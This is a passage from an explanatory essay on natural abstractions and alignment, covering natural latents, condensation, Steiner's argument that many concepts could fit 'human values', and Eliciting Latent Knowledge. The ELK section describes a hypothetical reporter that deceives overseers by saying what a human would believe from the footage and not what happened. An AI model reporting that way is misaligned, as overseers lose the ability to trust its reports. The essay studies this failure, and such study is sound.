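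Wentworth and Lorell calculate the error for a much cruder summary, whether most of the flips in a batch were heads or tails. If Alice takes this majority from the first batch, someone who saw only the second batch would have 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it on average. Nearly all of that comes from coins within about 0.03 of fair, which could easily give a majority of heads in one batch and tails in the other. Such coins make up about 6% of the possibilities. Each leaves roughly one bit of uncertainty, while a coin with a bias of 0.7 leaves practically none.

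If Bob's latent is the coin's bias, it mediates exactly, so ε_med is zero and the theorem limits the remaining uncertainty about Alice's majority, given Bob's latent, to 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. The majority contains about 1 bit of information, so Bob's latent accounts for at least 88% of it. (Treating the two batches separately halves the bound to 0.058 bits, because the first batch reveals its own majority with no error.) The same 0.12-bit limit would apply if Bob's latent were the betting odds, or where the weight lies inside the coin, as long as it made the batches independent.

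If X1 and X2 were single flips, the bias would still satisfy mediation, but one flip would give very little information about it. The same coin therefore has a useful natural latent for two large batches but not for two single flips.

### One latent for each set of variables

Two natural latents over the same variables must contain the same information, but this theorem doesn't determine which variables to look at. With 20 variables, there are 2^20 − 20 − 1 = 1,048,555 subsets of two or more. Each may have its own natural latent, share one with other subsets, or have none.

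Suppose, for example, that the 20 variables are batches of 1,000 flips. If they all come from one coin, every subset has approximately the same natural latent, which is the bias of that coin. Now suppose that they come from ten unrelated coins, with two batches from each. Only the ten pairs of batches from the same coin then have an informative natural latent. Another 59,028 subsets contain no two batches from the same coin, so their batches are independent and their natural latent is empty. The remaining 989,517 subsets have no natural latent at all. Each contains both batches from one coin and at least one from another. Only the first coin's bias can explain why its two batches are alike, but that bias can't be estimated from the other coin's batch.

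A million subsets may yield one concept, ten, or a great many, depending on how the world is structured. The theorem is therefore compatible with both Steiner's claim that there are many similar natural concepts and Wentworth's hope that there are few.

Uniqueness is also weaker than claim 1b, that natural abstractions are discrete. If X1 and X2 are two patches of a spinning gear, their natural latent contains both the rotation speed ω and the temperature T. The product ω · T is not enough on its own, because the patches share information that it leaves out. But ω · T and ω / T together contain the same information as ω and T, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer one pair to the other.

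We can separate speed from temperature by comparing the gear with other things. A second gear that meshes with it must turn at a speed in fixed proportion to ω, but may be hotter or colder. The surrounding air may be at the same temperature but does not rotate with the gear. Each comparison isolates one of the two quantities, but only because someone chose what to compare the gear with.

A commenter raised a related worry with Wentworth and Lorell that agents in the real world end up with a "fractal" of latents, with more and more detail at every scale. For alignment, the commenter thought, people would want to ignore the vast majority of them, and natural latents don't indicate which ones matter.

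The reply was that some latents are natural over much larger parts of the world than others. The pattern that cats share recurs all over the Earth, while one cat's genome recurs only in that cat's cells, so most agents are more likely to need the general concept. An agent that expects to spend a lot of time near one cat can also form a concept of that cat.

The commenter was not persuaded that the features common to all cats were the important ones. Cats matter greatly to a mouse, but for most other purposes their combined effect on the local ecology may matter more. The reply also helps less when two concepts apply to the same part of the world. "What people want" and "what people say they want" both describe patterns among all people, so comparing how widespread the patterns are won't show which one an AI should aim at.

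### Objections to the formal theory

In 2023, Chan, Lang and Jenner objected that Wentworth's definitions depended on how he divided a system into variables. If two particles on a line are always on the same side of zero, their positions contain redundant information, since you can tell from either one which side both are on. But a physicist could describe the same particles by their centre of mass and the signed distance from one to the other. Positions of 3 and 5 give a centre of 4 and a distance of 2, while positions of −5 and −3 give a centre of −4 and the same distance. You can't tell from the distance which side the particles are on, so the redundancy has disappeared even though the particles are the same.

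Wentworth replied that physics provides a strongly preferred way to divide up the world, because things affect what is near them. A variable that mixes the states of five distant places would make little sense, and an agent's senses would not normally deliver such a mixture. How an agent describes each place internally makes no difference to the result. A physicist working on a similar problem in quantum mechanics said that several researchers there also rely on locality in space to choose their variables. Jenner remained sceptical, since physicists ordinarily use the centre of mass. He added that many small local changes of description, applied one after another, can add up to one that mixes distant places.

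*Natural Latents* doesn't settle this disagreement. Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob can agree on how to divide their observations into X1 and X2. That assumption seems fairly safe for temperature or the shape of a tree, but it is much less clear what the parts should be for human values. They might be individual people, moments in one person's life, or separate choices, and each division could have a different latent.

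Chan, Lang and Jenner also objected that Wentworth's theorems concerned infinite limits. The telephone theorem describes what information survives over an unlimited distance, but most useful concepts matter only over moderate distances. The speed of a gear, for example, matters to someone a few feet away but not to someone in another galaxy. Wentworth agreed, and later admitted that the finite case had been harder than he expected. *Natural Latents* largely answers this objection, because its theorems apply to a finite number of variables and have explicit error bounds.

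It makes less progress on a third objection, that information theory ignores how a mind encodes what it knows. Some codes are easy to apply but practically impossible to reverse, so a scrambled message can contain all the information in the original even though nobody can recover the original from it. Two minds might therefore contain the same information without being able to translate between their concepts. Wentworth fully accepted this objection and said he was working on it. One reviewer similarly wanted the theory to address which abstractions a mind can learn with a realistic amount of data and computing power.

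The 2025 theorem allows A to be any function of B, however long it would take to compute, and B to be everything in Bob's model that connects X1 with X2 rather than one compact concept. If B is the complete state of Wentworth's molecule-by-molecule simulation, "tree" may well be a function of B, but the theorem doesn't help anyone find that function. Wentworth and Lorell say that agents would still have to do the hard work of matching words to natural latents.

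Chan, Lang and Jenner found other gaps in the proofs. Wentworth had claimed that the theory basically proved that good summaries are small, but the theorems didn't address their size, and he conceded that he had been overexcited. The 2025 paper has complete proofs, but they only show what follows if a natural latent exists. They don't show that most systems have one or that it will be small, so abstractability remains a question for experiments.

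Another reader doubted that redundancy could explain the concept "three". A rug, a sweater and a bottle on the floor make three objects, but nobody could infer the number from the bottle alone. Comparing many groups of three things might recover the number as something they share, but the groups need not have anything else in common, and someone would first have to decide what counts as a group.

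### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, deals with all the subsets of a set of variables at once. Abram Demski's review, *Condensation* (2025), explains it with an information desk where clerks look up answers in notebooks. Each notebook has tags for the questions it helps to answer, and a clerk must fetch every notebook with a relevant tag. The goal is to minimize the total text they fetch. Differential equations are useful for both fluid mechanics and population dynamics, so they should have their own notebook with both tags. When a visitor asks about both subjects, the clerk then fetches that material only once. Each notebook stands for a latent, and its tags show which variables the latent helps to explain.

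Kirchner gives a small example in *Elementary condensation* (2026). A coin flip picks a topic, animals or tools, and three more flips each pick one of two words from that topic, such as "cat" or "dog". Any two of the words together contain 3 bits, one for the topic and one for each choice of word. If a model stores every word separately, looking up two of them takes 4 bits, because both entries include the topic. If it stores the topic once, as a latent for all three words, the lookup takes only 3 bits, the minimum.

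A condensation is perfect when answering any set of questions requires reading only the minimum amount of information. Eisenstat proved that if two condensations of the same variables are perfect, each determines the other in a specific way. For any subset of the variables, the latents belonging to that subset and to all larger subsets containing it can be worked out from the corresponding latents in the other condensation. Gillen and Chiang showed in *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents* (2026) that the uniqueness of natural latents is a special case of this, in which all the variables share a single latent. Condensation can therefore describe a system of overlapping concepts, while Wentworth and Lorell's theorem deals with one concept at a time. But Demski notes that some sets of variables have no condensation that is even approximately perfect, and that the theory,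 like natural latents, ignores how much computation is needed.

Two models can agree overall without their individual concepts matching. In *Research directions in condensation* (2026), Eisenstat says that the latents of two nearly perfect condensations pair up one to one if the sets of variables they cover are different enough. Without that separation, he can show only that each latent in one model can be worked out from a small group of latents in the other. One of his examples is a random walk, in which a point moves one step left or right at random. One model might summarise a walk by its position at steps 250, 500 and 750, and another by its position at 230, 480 and 770, with both adding finer detail in between. A few positions from one model give a good estimate of any position in the other, but no single latent in either model has an exact counterpart.

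## The argument that there are too many natural abstractions

Even if minds get a limited set of concepts from the world, several of those concepts may fit the words "human values". Steiner made this objection in one of his "hot takes", a daily series of short pieces.

### Steiner's premises

His argument has four premises:

1. People describe one another using many ontologies, each built from different concepts.
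2. More than one of these ontologies contains something that people call "human values", and people use the different versions in different contexts.
3. If none of the versions is natural, pointing fails for lack of a shared concept. But if any of them is natural, it is just as plausible that nearly all of them are.
4. The versions need not be discrete. They could form a continuum.

He concludes from these that the structure of the world would still provide most of what is needed to point an AI at what people want, but not almost all of it. The larger the set of natural concepts with similar meanings, the more careful people must be with extensional definitions, and the higher their standards must be for telling good results from bad ones. He doesn't claim that pointing an AI at the right concept is impossible.

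Counting bits gives a rough idea of how much information people might still have to supply to pick out the right concept. Choosing one concept from a list of 1,000 takes about 10 bits, since 2^10 is 1,024, and choosing one from a list of a million takes about 20. Without a list, choosing one rule from all the possible ways of sorting n-bit pictures into two groups would take 2^n bits. By this measure, a list of natural abstractions could supply nearly all the information needed, and people could still choose the wrong concept from it.

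The first premise is easy to accept. Steiner illustrates it in a series of essays that ends with *Goodhart*. When he says that he likes dancing, he is dividing his life into large chunks, such as an evening out or a bus ride, but when he says that he likes tasting sugar, he is describing sensations that last a few seconds. Both statements are true, but an AI that considered only the sensations might keep him at home eating sugar, which he is quite sure he doesn't want.

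### Five things that "human values" could mean

Suppose Ruth, a retired bus driver, spends £40 a week on an online slot machine. She has told her AI assistant that she intends to quit, but she logs in every evening, partly to chat with the other players. She also believes strongly that adults should run their own affairs. The assistant controls her account, and its designers have pointed it at "human values".

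| What "human values" could mean | What the assistant might do |
|---|---|
| What people choose when the options are in front of them | Top up Ruth's account every evening |
| What people say they want | Close the account |
| What is good for people | Keep the account open for the company, but limit her spending |
| The moral principles people hold | Leave the account alone and let her decide |
| What people would want if they knew more and thought for longer | Suggest something she has never considered, such as a weekly card game with her neighbours |

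All five meanings support calling an ambulance if Ruth collapses, and they probably lead to the same action in most other situations too. So someone could point an AI at the wrong meaning, watch it behave well for months, and not notice the mistake.

Researchers use the phrase "human values" in different ways. The IEAI, an AI ethics institute in Munich, follows the philosopher Iason Gabriel in separating preferences, instructions, interests and values as targets for alignment (IEAI 2026). In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala argues that preferences are not an adequate definition of values. He proposes that values are mental representations that encode the brain's value function, which is roughly its learned estimate of how rewarding things will be. According to *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, researchers often work on aligning AI with human values without specifying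 what they mean by the term. This supports Steiner's second premise, at least for the people most likely to try to point an AI at human values.

The phrase also doesn't specify whose values. One reader of Steiner's argument wanted an AI that followed his own values, because the values of people in general include disgust and favouritism towards one's own group. Another replied that giving the first powerful AI one person's values amounts to taking over the world, unless that person wants to hand power back. Each meaning in the table could apply to Ruth, her town, everyone alive, or everyone who will ever live. Combining many people's values also requires deciding how much weight each person gets, and those weights can vary continuously.

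### Would nearly all the versions be natural?

The third premise is the least secure. Steiner says it seems just as plausible, but he gives little argument for it. One reasonable argument is that each version helps somebody predict or explain something. A shopkeeper needs to know what customers will choose, and a doctor needs to know what will keep patients well. If usefulness makes one version natural, it should make others natural too.

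But the versions are not equally useful for prediction. Ruth's past choices are a good guide to what she will do tonight, while what she would want after years of careful thought is a poor one, because she will probably never do that thinking. The version that people would most like a powerful AI to follow may therefore be one of the least natural. That would make it harder to point the AI at the right concept than in the situation Steiner describes, since the AI would have plenty of rival concepts and might lack the intended one.

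His argument doesn't need the fourth premise, because a thousand separate concepts would cause trouble even with clear gaps between them. Wentworth thinks that people who live with a lot of snow may have many finely divided concepts of it, each of them unambiguous. If so, the concepts wouldn't blur together, but a listener would still have to work out which kind of snow the speaker meant.

If concepts formed a continuum, their vague boundaries would be a further problem. Steiner (2019), in *How to get value learning and reference wrong*, compares goodness to the concept of a heap, which has no exact definition. The same pile of sand may count as a heap in a kitchen but not on a building site. People accept this about heaps because little depends on the answer. But they tend to assume that goodness has an essence for an AI to find, which Steiner came to doubt. Whether the concepts inside real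 networks have gaps between them is an empirical question.

### How many examples would it take?

A simple calculation can only illustrate how much the number of rival concepts matters, because nobody has counted the natural concepts near "human values" or measured how far apart they are.

Suppose that people choose cases at random and label every one of them correctly. There are N rival concepts, and each differs from the intended concept on a share e of cases. A single random label has a chance of 1 − e of failing to rule out a particular rival. After m labels, the chance that this rival still fits all of them is (1 − e)^m. The chance that at least one of the N rivals still fits is therefore no more than

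N · (1 − e)^m

For this to be below some small number d, the number of labels must be about

m = ln(N/d) / e

where ln is the natural logarithm. With 1,000 rivals that each differ on 1% of cases, an average of 366 remain after 100 labels, and between 6 and 7 remain after 500. About 990 labels bring the chance that any remain below 5%. The table gives the number of labels for other cases, with d always at 5%.

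| Number of rivals | Share of cases on which each one differs | Correct labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | about 990 |
| 10,000 | 1% | about 1,220 |
| 1,000,000 | 1% | about 1,700 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | about 9,900 |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | about 99,000 |

Steiner once guessed that his approach would involve around 10,000 models of a person's preferences, most of them overlapping. If each of the others differed from the intended model on 1% of cases, people would need to provide only about a quarter more labels to pick it out from 10,000 models than from 1,000. Making the rivals a hundred times closer to the intended model would multiply the number of labels by a hundred. A million concepts that were easy to tell apart would therefore cause less trouble than a handful of very close ones. The name "too many natural abstractions" is slightly misleading, because the difficulty depends far more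 on how close the concepts are than on how many there are.

A critic of *Natural language understanding of "right" will yield normativity* similarly argued that complicated values aren't necessarily a different kind of thing to learn, and that the learner needs data in proportion to the information it takes to specify them. The formula gives the same result, since doubling the number of bits needed to pick out the concept roughly doubles the number of labels needed, as long as rival concepts are no closer to it than before.

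This also makes a continuum of concepts less of a problem. Suppose that versions of "human values" differ in 20 parameters, such as how much weight they give to freedom or to people not yet born, and that each parameter has 100 settings. That makes 100^20 combinations, but about 9,500 labels would be enough to rule out every one that differs from the intended combination on at least 1% of cases. If the parameters were continuous, more labels could shrink the differences between the remaining combinations and the intended one but never eliminate them.

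People can also do better than choosing cases at random. If they know what a rival concept is, they can look for a case where it differs from the intended one and rule it out with one label. For example, a forestry agency worried about the rival "living tree" can photograph a dead tree. Ruling out 1,000 rivals this way takes at most 1,000 labels, however rarely they differ from the intended concept, and as few as 10 if each case rules out half of those left. But somebody has to think of the rivals first, which is much harder for concepts that people don't have words for.

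### Cases outside the training data

The calculation assumes that the kinds of cases the AI meets in use will be the same as those people labelled in training. If a rival concept differs from the intended one only on other kinds of cases, e is zero for every label, and no number of labels will rule the rival out.

Suppose a drug company invents a pill that removes the wish to stop gambling. If Ruth takes it, she will say she is happy with her account as it is. An assistant that aims at what people say they want might recommend the pill, because it would make her stated wishes match what she already does. Many people would say this defeats her wishes. Training examples written before anyone had thought of the pill could not have included it, so their labels would fit both views equally well.

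A commenter on *Producing similar AI human concept spaces* thought such cases were the hard part of the whole problem. The commenter didn't expect a superhuman AI to classify familiar kinds of suffering as good, but worried that its concept of "good" would have many degrees of freedom in situations unlike any the AI had learned from. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* raises a similar worry about current language models, whose idea of goodness may match the human one in very many ways and still diverge from it under strong optimisation.

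Optimisation makes even ordinary differences more serious. The share e is the chance that a rival gives the wrong answer on a random case, but an AI looking for the best plan doesn't choose at random. Suppose it considers 1,000 plans and its concept greatly overrates 1% of them. About ten plans will then score far too high, and the AI will probably pick one of them. A concept that is right 99% of the time can therefore lead to a bad plan almost every time.

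This strongly supports the second half of Steiner's conclusion, that people need higher standards for judging results. An AI may pass every test because the tests resemble its training. In *Goodhart*, he challenges anyone with a favourite method of detecting human values to state how it models humans, explain why that way is good, and compare it with some reasonable alternatives. For Ruth's assistant, a tester would have to look for situations where the five meanings lead to different actions and check which meaning the assistant follows.

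### Does the phrase refer to one thing?

Before Steiner wrote his objection, he and Wentworth had argued about whether human values have a single true description. In a discussion of *The Pointers Problem*, Steiner compared descriptions of values to fractions that approximate pi. 3 is easy to remember, 22/7 is more accurate, and 355/113 is more accurate still. None of them is the one true fraction for pi, and the best one depends on how much simplicity someone will give up for accuracy. He thought describing human values involves a huge number of choices like this.

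Wentworth agreed that a human can seem to want different things at different levels of description, but he denied that this makes "human values" ambiguous. He imagined programming a goal into a robot. Someone studying the robot's circuits might attribute a different goal to it than someone studying its machine code. The phrase "the goal I programmed into the robot" would still be unambiguous, because it belongs to his own model of the world, which already fixes the level of description.

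The example works because somebody wrote down the robot's goal, but nobody wrote down Ruth's. Steiner later gave an example from his own life. He wants to survive, but he also drives a car, which is dangerous. More than one model of him fits this behavior. In one, survival is his real goal and driving is a mistake, which he makes because driving is normal in his culture and he has no feel for the statistics. In another, he is fairly rational and is trading some safety for other things he wants.

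His opponent in that discussion replied that behaviour isn't the only evidence. We can infer a lot about what humans probably want from the fact that they evolved by natural selection, and we could learn how intelligent they are by studying their brains. Steiner accepted this only for someone who already knows what evolved creatures tend to want, because he considered that knowledge another judgment about how to interpret behaviour. The opponent also objected that if there is no fact about what people want overall, there is no fact about whether an AI is aligned with them, and so there can be no alignment problem.

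Steiner answers this last point best in *Goodhart*. He thinks an AI only needs to end up somewhere in a "fuzzy blob" of values that an observer could reasonably attribute to people, rather than find their one true set of values. Some results would still be clearly outside the blob, so alignment would still be a real problem.

This answer weakens his own objection. If many of the versions are acceptable, people don't have to rule those out, so N should count only the unacceptable ones. In Ruth's case, limiting her spending and leaving her alone might both be acceptable, while topping up her account every evening might not. The large number of concepts is then a problem only to the extent that the unacceptable ones are hard to tell from the acceptable ones.

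An AI might also avoid choosing between the versions by keeping many of them and acting cautiously when they differ. Steiner imagines ten models of a person's taste in food. Nine rate a certain meal at 2 out of 10, and the last rates it at 1,000 out of 10. The average is about 102, so an AI that used the average would choose this meal over one that all ten models rate at 9. An AI that gave more weight to the lowest ratings would choose the second meal. Steiner recommends something like this cautious approach because he doubts that the strange situations where the models differ most contain extremely good outcomes that most of the models miss. He expects that the idea of human preferences stops making sense there.

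Caution may leave the AI with very little it can do. If it checks each plan against 10,000 models and rejects any plan that fails under even one of them, it will probably reject almost every plan. A reader of *Goodhart* pointed out that sometimes every option is unlike anything in the training data, because the future differs from the past, especially if people want AI to invent new technologies. Steiner has not shown how an AI should combine the models in such a case, and he lists comparing preferences across ontologies as an unsolved problem.

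### Degrees of naturalness

In *Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions*, the pseudonymous DragonGod concedes that there are many natural abstractions but denies that they are all equally natural. DragonGod suggests judging a concept's naturalness both by how many efficient learning algorithms favour it and by how simple its embedding is in efficient representations of the universe. A concept with a shorter embedding is easier to point to. AI systems would then use the most natural concept in any cluster of similar ones, and the others would matter much less.

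For values, DragonGod starts with "ideal values", the subset of human values that people would be happy for a powerful system to optimise for if they were fully informed. A weaker definition includes whatever the system could optimise for without causing an existential catastrophe. DragonGod guesses that the most natural concept nearby is a minimal core of these values rather than the ideal values themselves. This core would contain what the different specific models of human values have in common.

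One commenter pointed out that this seems to grant Steiner's point, because the AI would learn something other than the values people want it to optimise. Another asked what anyone could do with the minimal core. The first answer was that most systems that learn from human data without labels may end up with it, but the commenter replied that this explained only how an AI would get the core, not what use it would be. The second answer was that optimising for the core would be existentially safe, but neither DragonGod nor anyone else in the discussion gave an argument for that.

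Ruth's case suggests why it needs one. All five meanings imply that the assistant should call an ambulance when she collapses, and perhaps that it should keep her alive and out of pain, but they have no shared implication for her gambling. An AI that optimised only for the common part would have no reason to protect her savings, her friendships or her freedom, and might sacrifice them for a tiny improvement in her health. The common part looks more promising as a limit on what an AI may do while it pursues some other goal. A rule against doing anything that is bad under all five meanings would rule out many disasters, but people would still have to specify the other goal.

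### Lewis and Dupré on natural kinds

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether the world has a preferred set of categories. In the 1980s, David Lewis used naturalness to explain how words get their meanings. He was responding to Hilary Putnam, who had argued that the way people use words always fits many different interpretations of them. People's use of "green", for example, fits both the ordinary colour and Nelson Goodman's invented colour "grue", which applies to green things first examined before a certain future date and to blue things not examined before then. Until that date, every green thing that anyone has examined is also grue.

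In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983) and *Putnam's Paradox* (1984), Lewis answered that some properties are objectively more natural than others. The right interpretation of a word has to fit how people use it and also favour natural properties over unnatural ones. "Green" means green because grue is much less natural. Lewis thought that the most natural properties were those of fundamental physics, and that other properties were more natural the shorter their definitions in terms of these.

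If Lewis is right, a preference for natural properties can rule out grue, which no number of labels can do because grue differs from green only outside the training data. Steiner gives a similar example from communication. Someone with broken Latin could teach an ancient Roman to pick out horses by pointing, because the Roman already has a concept of a horse and needs only a short hint. Explaining potassium-40, a radioactive form of potassium, would take a very long time, even though a horse is physically far more complicated. The hint works only if the speaker and the Roman share a ranking of concepts, and that ranking comes from the Roman's mind and experience as well as from physics.

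John Dupré argued in *Natural Kinds and Biological Taxa* (1981) and *The Disorder of Things* (1993) that there are many equally good ways to classify living things, each suited to a different purpose. On this view, which he called promiscuous realism, the groups are real but no single classification is privileged. Botanists at the time put onions and garlic in the lily family, for example, while a cook has good reasons to keep garlic and lilies apart. Even trees don't form a single evolutionary branch, since an oak is more closely related to a daisy than to a pine.

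Part of this dispute came up again in a discussion of *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*. One participant noted that whether things form a cluster depends on how similarity is measured. Colours that are close together in terms of red, green and blue may be far apart in terms of hue, saturation and lightness. The natural abstractions hypothesis therefore seems to need a natural measure of similarity. Another participant replied that information theory avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on choosing a similarity measure, but the first doubted that anyone had shown that this approach produces concepts that are especially useful for prediction.

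Lewis's view is most convincing for things close to physics, such as temperature or electric charge. Human values are far from physics, and by his measure every version of them would need an extremely long definition. It's hard to see how small differences between such definitions could settle which version people mean. Dupré's view seems to fit values better. The most useful concept of values for a shopkeeper is what people choose, while for a doctor it is what is good for them. If Dupré is right about cases like this, the question of which version is most natural has no answer until someone says what the concept is for.

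An AI in training has a purpose of sorts, because its developers reward it for predicting text or getting good ratings. That purpose could produce a ranking of concepts by their usefulness for the training task, even if the world itself provides no ranking. But the version of a concept that people want may be well below the top.

### When a ranking helps

The earlier calculation treated all the rivals alike. Suppose instead that an AI adopts the most natural concept that fits every label. Then only the rivals that rank above the intended concept matter, and N is the number of those. If the intended concept ranks first, the AI will choose it as soon as it has enough labels to know roughly what the subject is. DragonGod's reply would then succeed completely, no matter how many other natural concepts there were.

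Now suppose that only one rival ranks above the intended concept, and that it differs from the concept on 1% of cases. People need about 300 correct labels to bring the chance of choosing the rival below 5%. They would need about 990 with 1,000 such rivals, and far fewer than 300 with none. If the single rival differs on only 0.01% of cases, they need about 30,000 labels.

If the higher-ranked rival differs from the intended concept only outside the training data, an AI that always prefers the more natural concept will choose the rival every time, and adding more labels of the same kind won't change that. The ranking then does harm, because an AI without it might have chosen the intended concept by luck. Lewis's solution selects green over grue because green is more natural, so it would misinterpret anyone who really meant grue. People who want an AI to follow their considered wishes rather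 than their habits may be in a similar position.

Even if naturalness comes in degrees, DragonGod's reply also needs evidence that the concept people want is the most natural of those that fit the labels. DragonGod guesses that a different concept, the minimal core, is the most natural.

### Narrow tasks

One reader of Steiner's argument replied that people don't need to point an AI at human values. The reader thought it would be enough if natural abstractions worked for something like Yudkowsky's task of copying a strawberry cell by cell. The AI would have to solve a technical problem, understand what it means to leave no strange side effects, avoid optimising the world very hard, and shut down safely afterwards. Another reader, discussing the hypothesis more generally, was also more optimistic about plans that need only some human concepts to be natural.

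This reply avoids much of the difficulty. Far fewer concepts are close to "cell" than to "human values", and biologists can check the result under a microscope. A mistake about which features of a cell to copy would usually produce a bad strawberry rather than a catastrophe. An AI doing a task with a clear end also has fewer chances to encounter situations unlike its training.

But "no strange side effects" is a broader concept than it looks, because which side effects the AI should avoid depends on what people care about. Copying a strawberry will warm the laboratory slightly, use electricity and produce waste, and it may use up a chemical that a hospital needs. Some of the rival versions of "human values" therefore lead to rival versions of "side effect". Designers could tell the AI to keep every change small, whether or not anyone cares about it, but the AI might then be unable to finish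 the task.

In *Goodhart*, Steiner considers several proposals for AI systems that avoid large effects, optimise only mildly or avoid gaining much power. He thinks they would help keep the world within the range where human preferences make sense, but that they could have serious drawbacks for anyone who wanted to make big changes and would do little to prevent bad outcomes of a familiar kind. Such systems usually have a few settings that people can easily adjust, but these can't express everything people might want to tell a system about how it should understand them.

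The reader who proposed narrow tasks suggested that an AI could later help to create uploads, which are working digital copies of particular people's brains. The uploads could then do the research needed to align a more powerful AI with human values. This replaces the problem of describing people's values with the engineering problem of copying people accurately, and "the same brain" might be a clearer target. The uploads would have the values of the people they were copied from, though, and the reader accepted that how they used their influence would be a problem of governance.

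## The argument that training favours the wrong nearby concept

Steiner's objection is about the many concepts that resemble the intended one. A narrower objection requires only one or two of them. It holds that training pushes an AI towards a particular wrong concept because that concept fits the training signal at least as well as the intended one does. For example, if a forestry agency wants an AI to look after trees, the wrong concept could be "whatever people would call a tree" or "whatever looks like a tree from the outside", and a good enough fake would satisfy both.

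### What people would call a tree

A language model learns to predict text that people have written. People write "tree" when they judge that something is a tree, and they sometimes judge wrongly. *[ASoT] Some thoughts on human abstractions* argues that training therefore favours a model that represents how people judge, mistakes included, because this predicts their words better than whether the thing really is a tree.

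It is also hard to say what "really a tree" means. It could mean whatever a person would count as a tree after improving their idea of one in ways they endorse, such as studying biology, for as long as it takes. This process might never settle on an answer. Their final idea, like the considered wishes of Ruth, the retired bus driver, would also be a poor guide to what people do now.

Telling the AI in words to protect trees doesn't solve the problem, because the model learned the word "tree" from the same fallible people. Adding "I mean actual trees" may not help either. An AI may understand what you want to know but still have to extract the answer from a very detailed model of the world, as with Wentworth's simulated forest. If nothing in training required it to do this, it may not have learned how.

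This argument seems too strong for ordinary trees, because people also write about their mistakes, in sentences such as "the pine turned out to be a phone mast". To predict a story in which a fake tree fools someone, a model must track both what the thing is and what the character takes it for. So training rewards learning both concepts when people eventually discover their mistakes. The argument is more convincing for mistakes that nobody discovers, because no text records them.

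The argument is also more convincing for values. A reader pointed out to Wentworth that an AI good at predicting people would probably have several concepts of what different groups say about human values. If the training data consist of what people say, any of these concepts could fit the data better than human values themselves. Wentworth agreed, and said this was why he expected alignment by default to fail in most cases even if the natural abstractions hypothesis is true.

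### Questions people can't check

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, turned this difficulty into a research problem. They imagine an AI that protects a diamond by operating the machinery of a vault. One part of the AI, the predictor, uses the camera footage so far and a proposed series of actions to predict what the camera will show next. People watch the predicted footage and approve the plans that seem to keep the diamond safe. But under some plans, a thief might take the diamond and leave a screen showing a picture of it in front of the camera. The predicted footage would look fine, even though the predictor must have taken the screen into account to produce it.

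The developers therefore add a reporter, which uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on simple plans, where people can tell what happened. Two very different reporters would get every answer right:

- A direct translator finds what the predictor represents about the diamond and puts it into human terms.
- A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the footage and gives that answer.

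The direct translator and the human simulator give different answers only when something happens that a person couldn't detect. If the thief's screen is perfect, the translator answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes".

Harder training examples only partly solve the problem. Suppose someone carries out a trick that would fool an ordinary observer, then labels the result correctly. A reporter that simulates an ordinary observer will get the label wrong. But a reporter that simulates an observer careful enough to check for every trick a human could invent will still match the labels. It will fail only on tricks that depend on something no human understands, and people can't make training examples of those.

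Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved a general version of this in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Suppose an engineer labels code as correct or incorrect and makes no mistakes during training, but would miss some subtler bugs. If a training method selects AIs only by their behaviour, and does not favour any among those that do equally well, it may produce an AI that predicts the engineer's verdict instead of honestly reporting whether the code works.

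Friedl and colleagues assume that the AI and its developers divide the world into the same variables, and that every question refers clearly to one of them. This matters for the natural abstractions hypothesis because it means the problem would remain even if the AI shared every human concept. But they prove only that training may go wrong, not that it probably will. Real training methods usually favour simpler solutions, so the risk depends a lot on which reporter is simpler.

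### Which reporter is simpler?

The human simulator could be simpler than the direct translator, even though it needs a whole model of human reasoning and the translator only has to look up an answer. Christiano and colleagues show how this could happen in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to three fixed rules. In their example, people living in this world can see only how many cells are on in each large block, and they think in terms of moving objects. The predictor tracks every cell. To translate for these people, a reporter must store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each kind of object, and a pattern with twice as many cells takes twice as much storage. To simulate them, it needs only the rules they use for how objects behave, and the storage for those rules grows more slowly as objects get larger. If the objects are large enough, the human simulator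 is simpler.

Natural abstractions would help here, because the translator could be short if the predictor already represented objects compactly. *[ASoT] Some thoughts on human abstractions* describes this as one of the main remaining reasons for hope, but also predicts that an AI's ontology will move further from the human one as the AI becomes more capable. Another difficulty is that a language model also needs to predict human judgement. If it represents that compactly too, the human simulator also needs little more than a lookup. The hypothesis therefore makes training more likely to favour the intended concept, but does not guarantee it.

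Collin Burns, who has researched how to find truth inside language models, has suggested another reason to think that the truthful reporter is simple. A list of correct answers to questions nobody can yet answer, such as whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, could in theory single it out, and the list might be fairly short. The reply is that a short description can take an enormous amount of computation to carry out, so the procedure a network would have to run could still be very complicated.

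Christiano and colleagues were more hopeful about penalising reporters for the computation they use. A human simulator has to reason from the footage from scratch for each question, whereas a direct translator might reuse work that the predictor has already done. They could not rule out that, with some set of training questions, the direct translator would need less computation than the human simulator.

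Other remedies face versions of the same rival. One proposal in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* was to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. The counterexample was a reporter that uses the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the stories a human would find consistent with the footage, so its answers vary more without being more honest. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a language model with evaluators of varying quality, telling it how good each one is, and then asking for the answer an ideal evaluator would accept. This stops the model from fitting one fixed evaluator, but a model that simulates whichever evaluator it is told about would fit the training data just as well. Nobody can check whether the model's idea of an ideal evaluator is right, either.

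### When some of the labels are wrong

So far the labels have all been correct, which leaves the two concepts tied. If people make mistakes that follow a pattern, the rival pulls ahead. Suppose the forestry agency's staff label 10,000 photographs:

| What the photograph shows | Photographs | Is it a tree? | Staff's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trees in plain view | 6,000 | Yes | Tree |
| Rocks, sheds and lamp posts | 3,900 | No | Not a tree |
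| Phone masts disguised as pines | 60 | No | Tree |
| Bare saplings that look like stakes | 40 | Yes | Not a tree |

"Tree" gets 100 of the labels wrong. "What the staff would call a tree" gets all of them right.

The rival may still be the more complicated concept, because it includes facts about what the staff can and can't recognise. Suppose that it takes K more bits to describe than "tree" does. A learner that uses "tree" has to treat the mistakes as exceptions. If a share ε of the labels are mistakes, recording the exceptions takes about

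h = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

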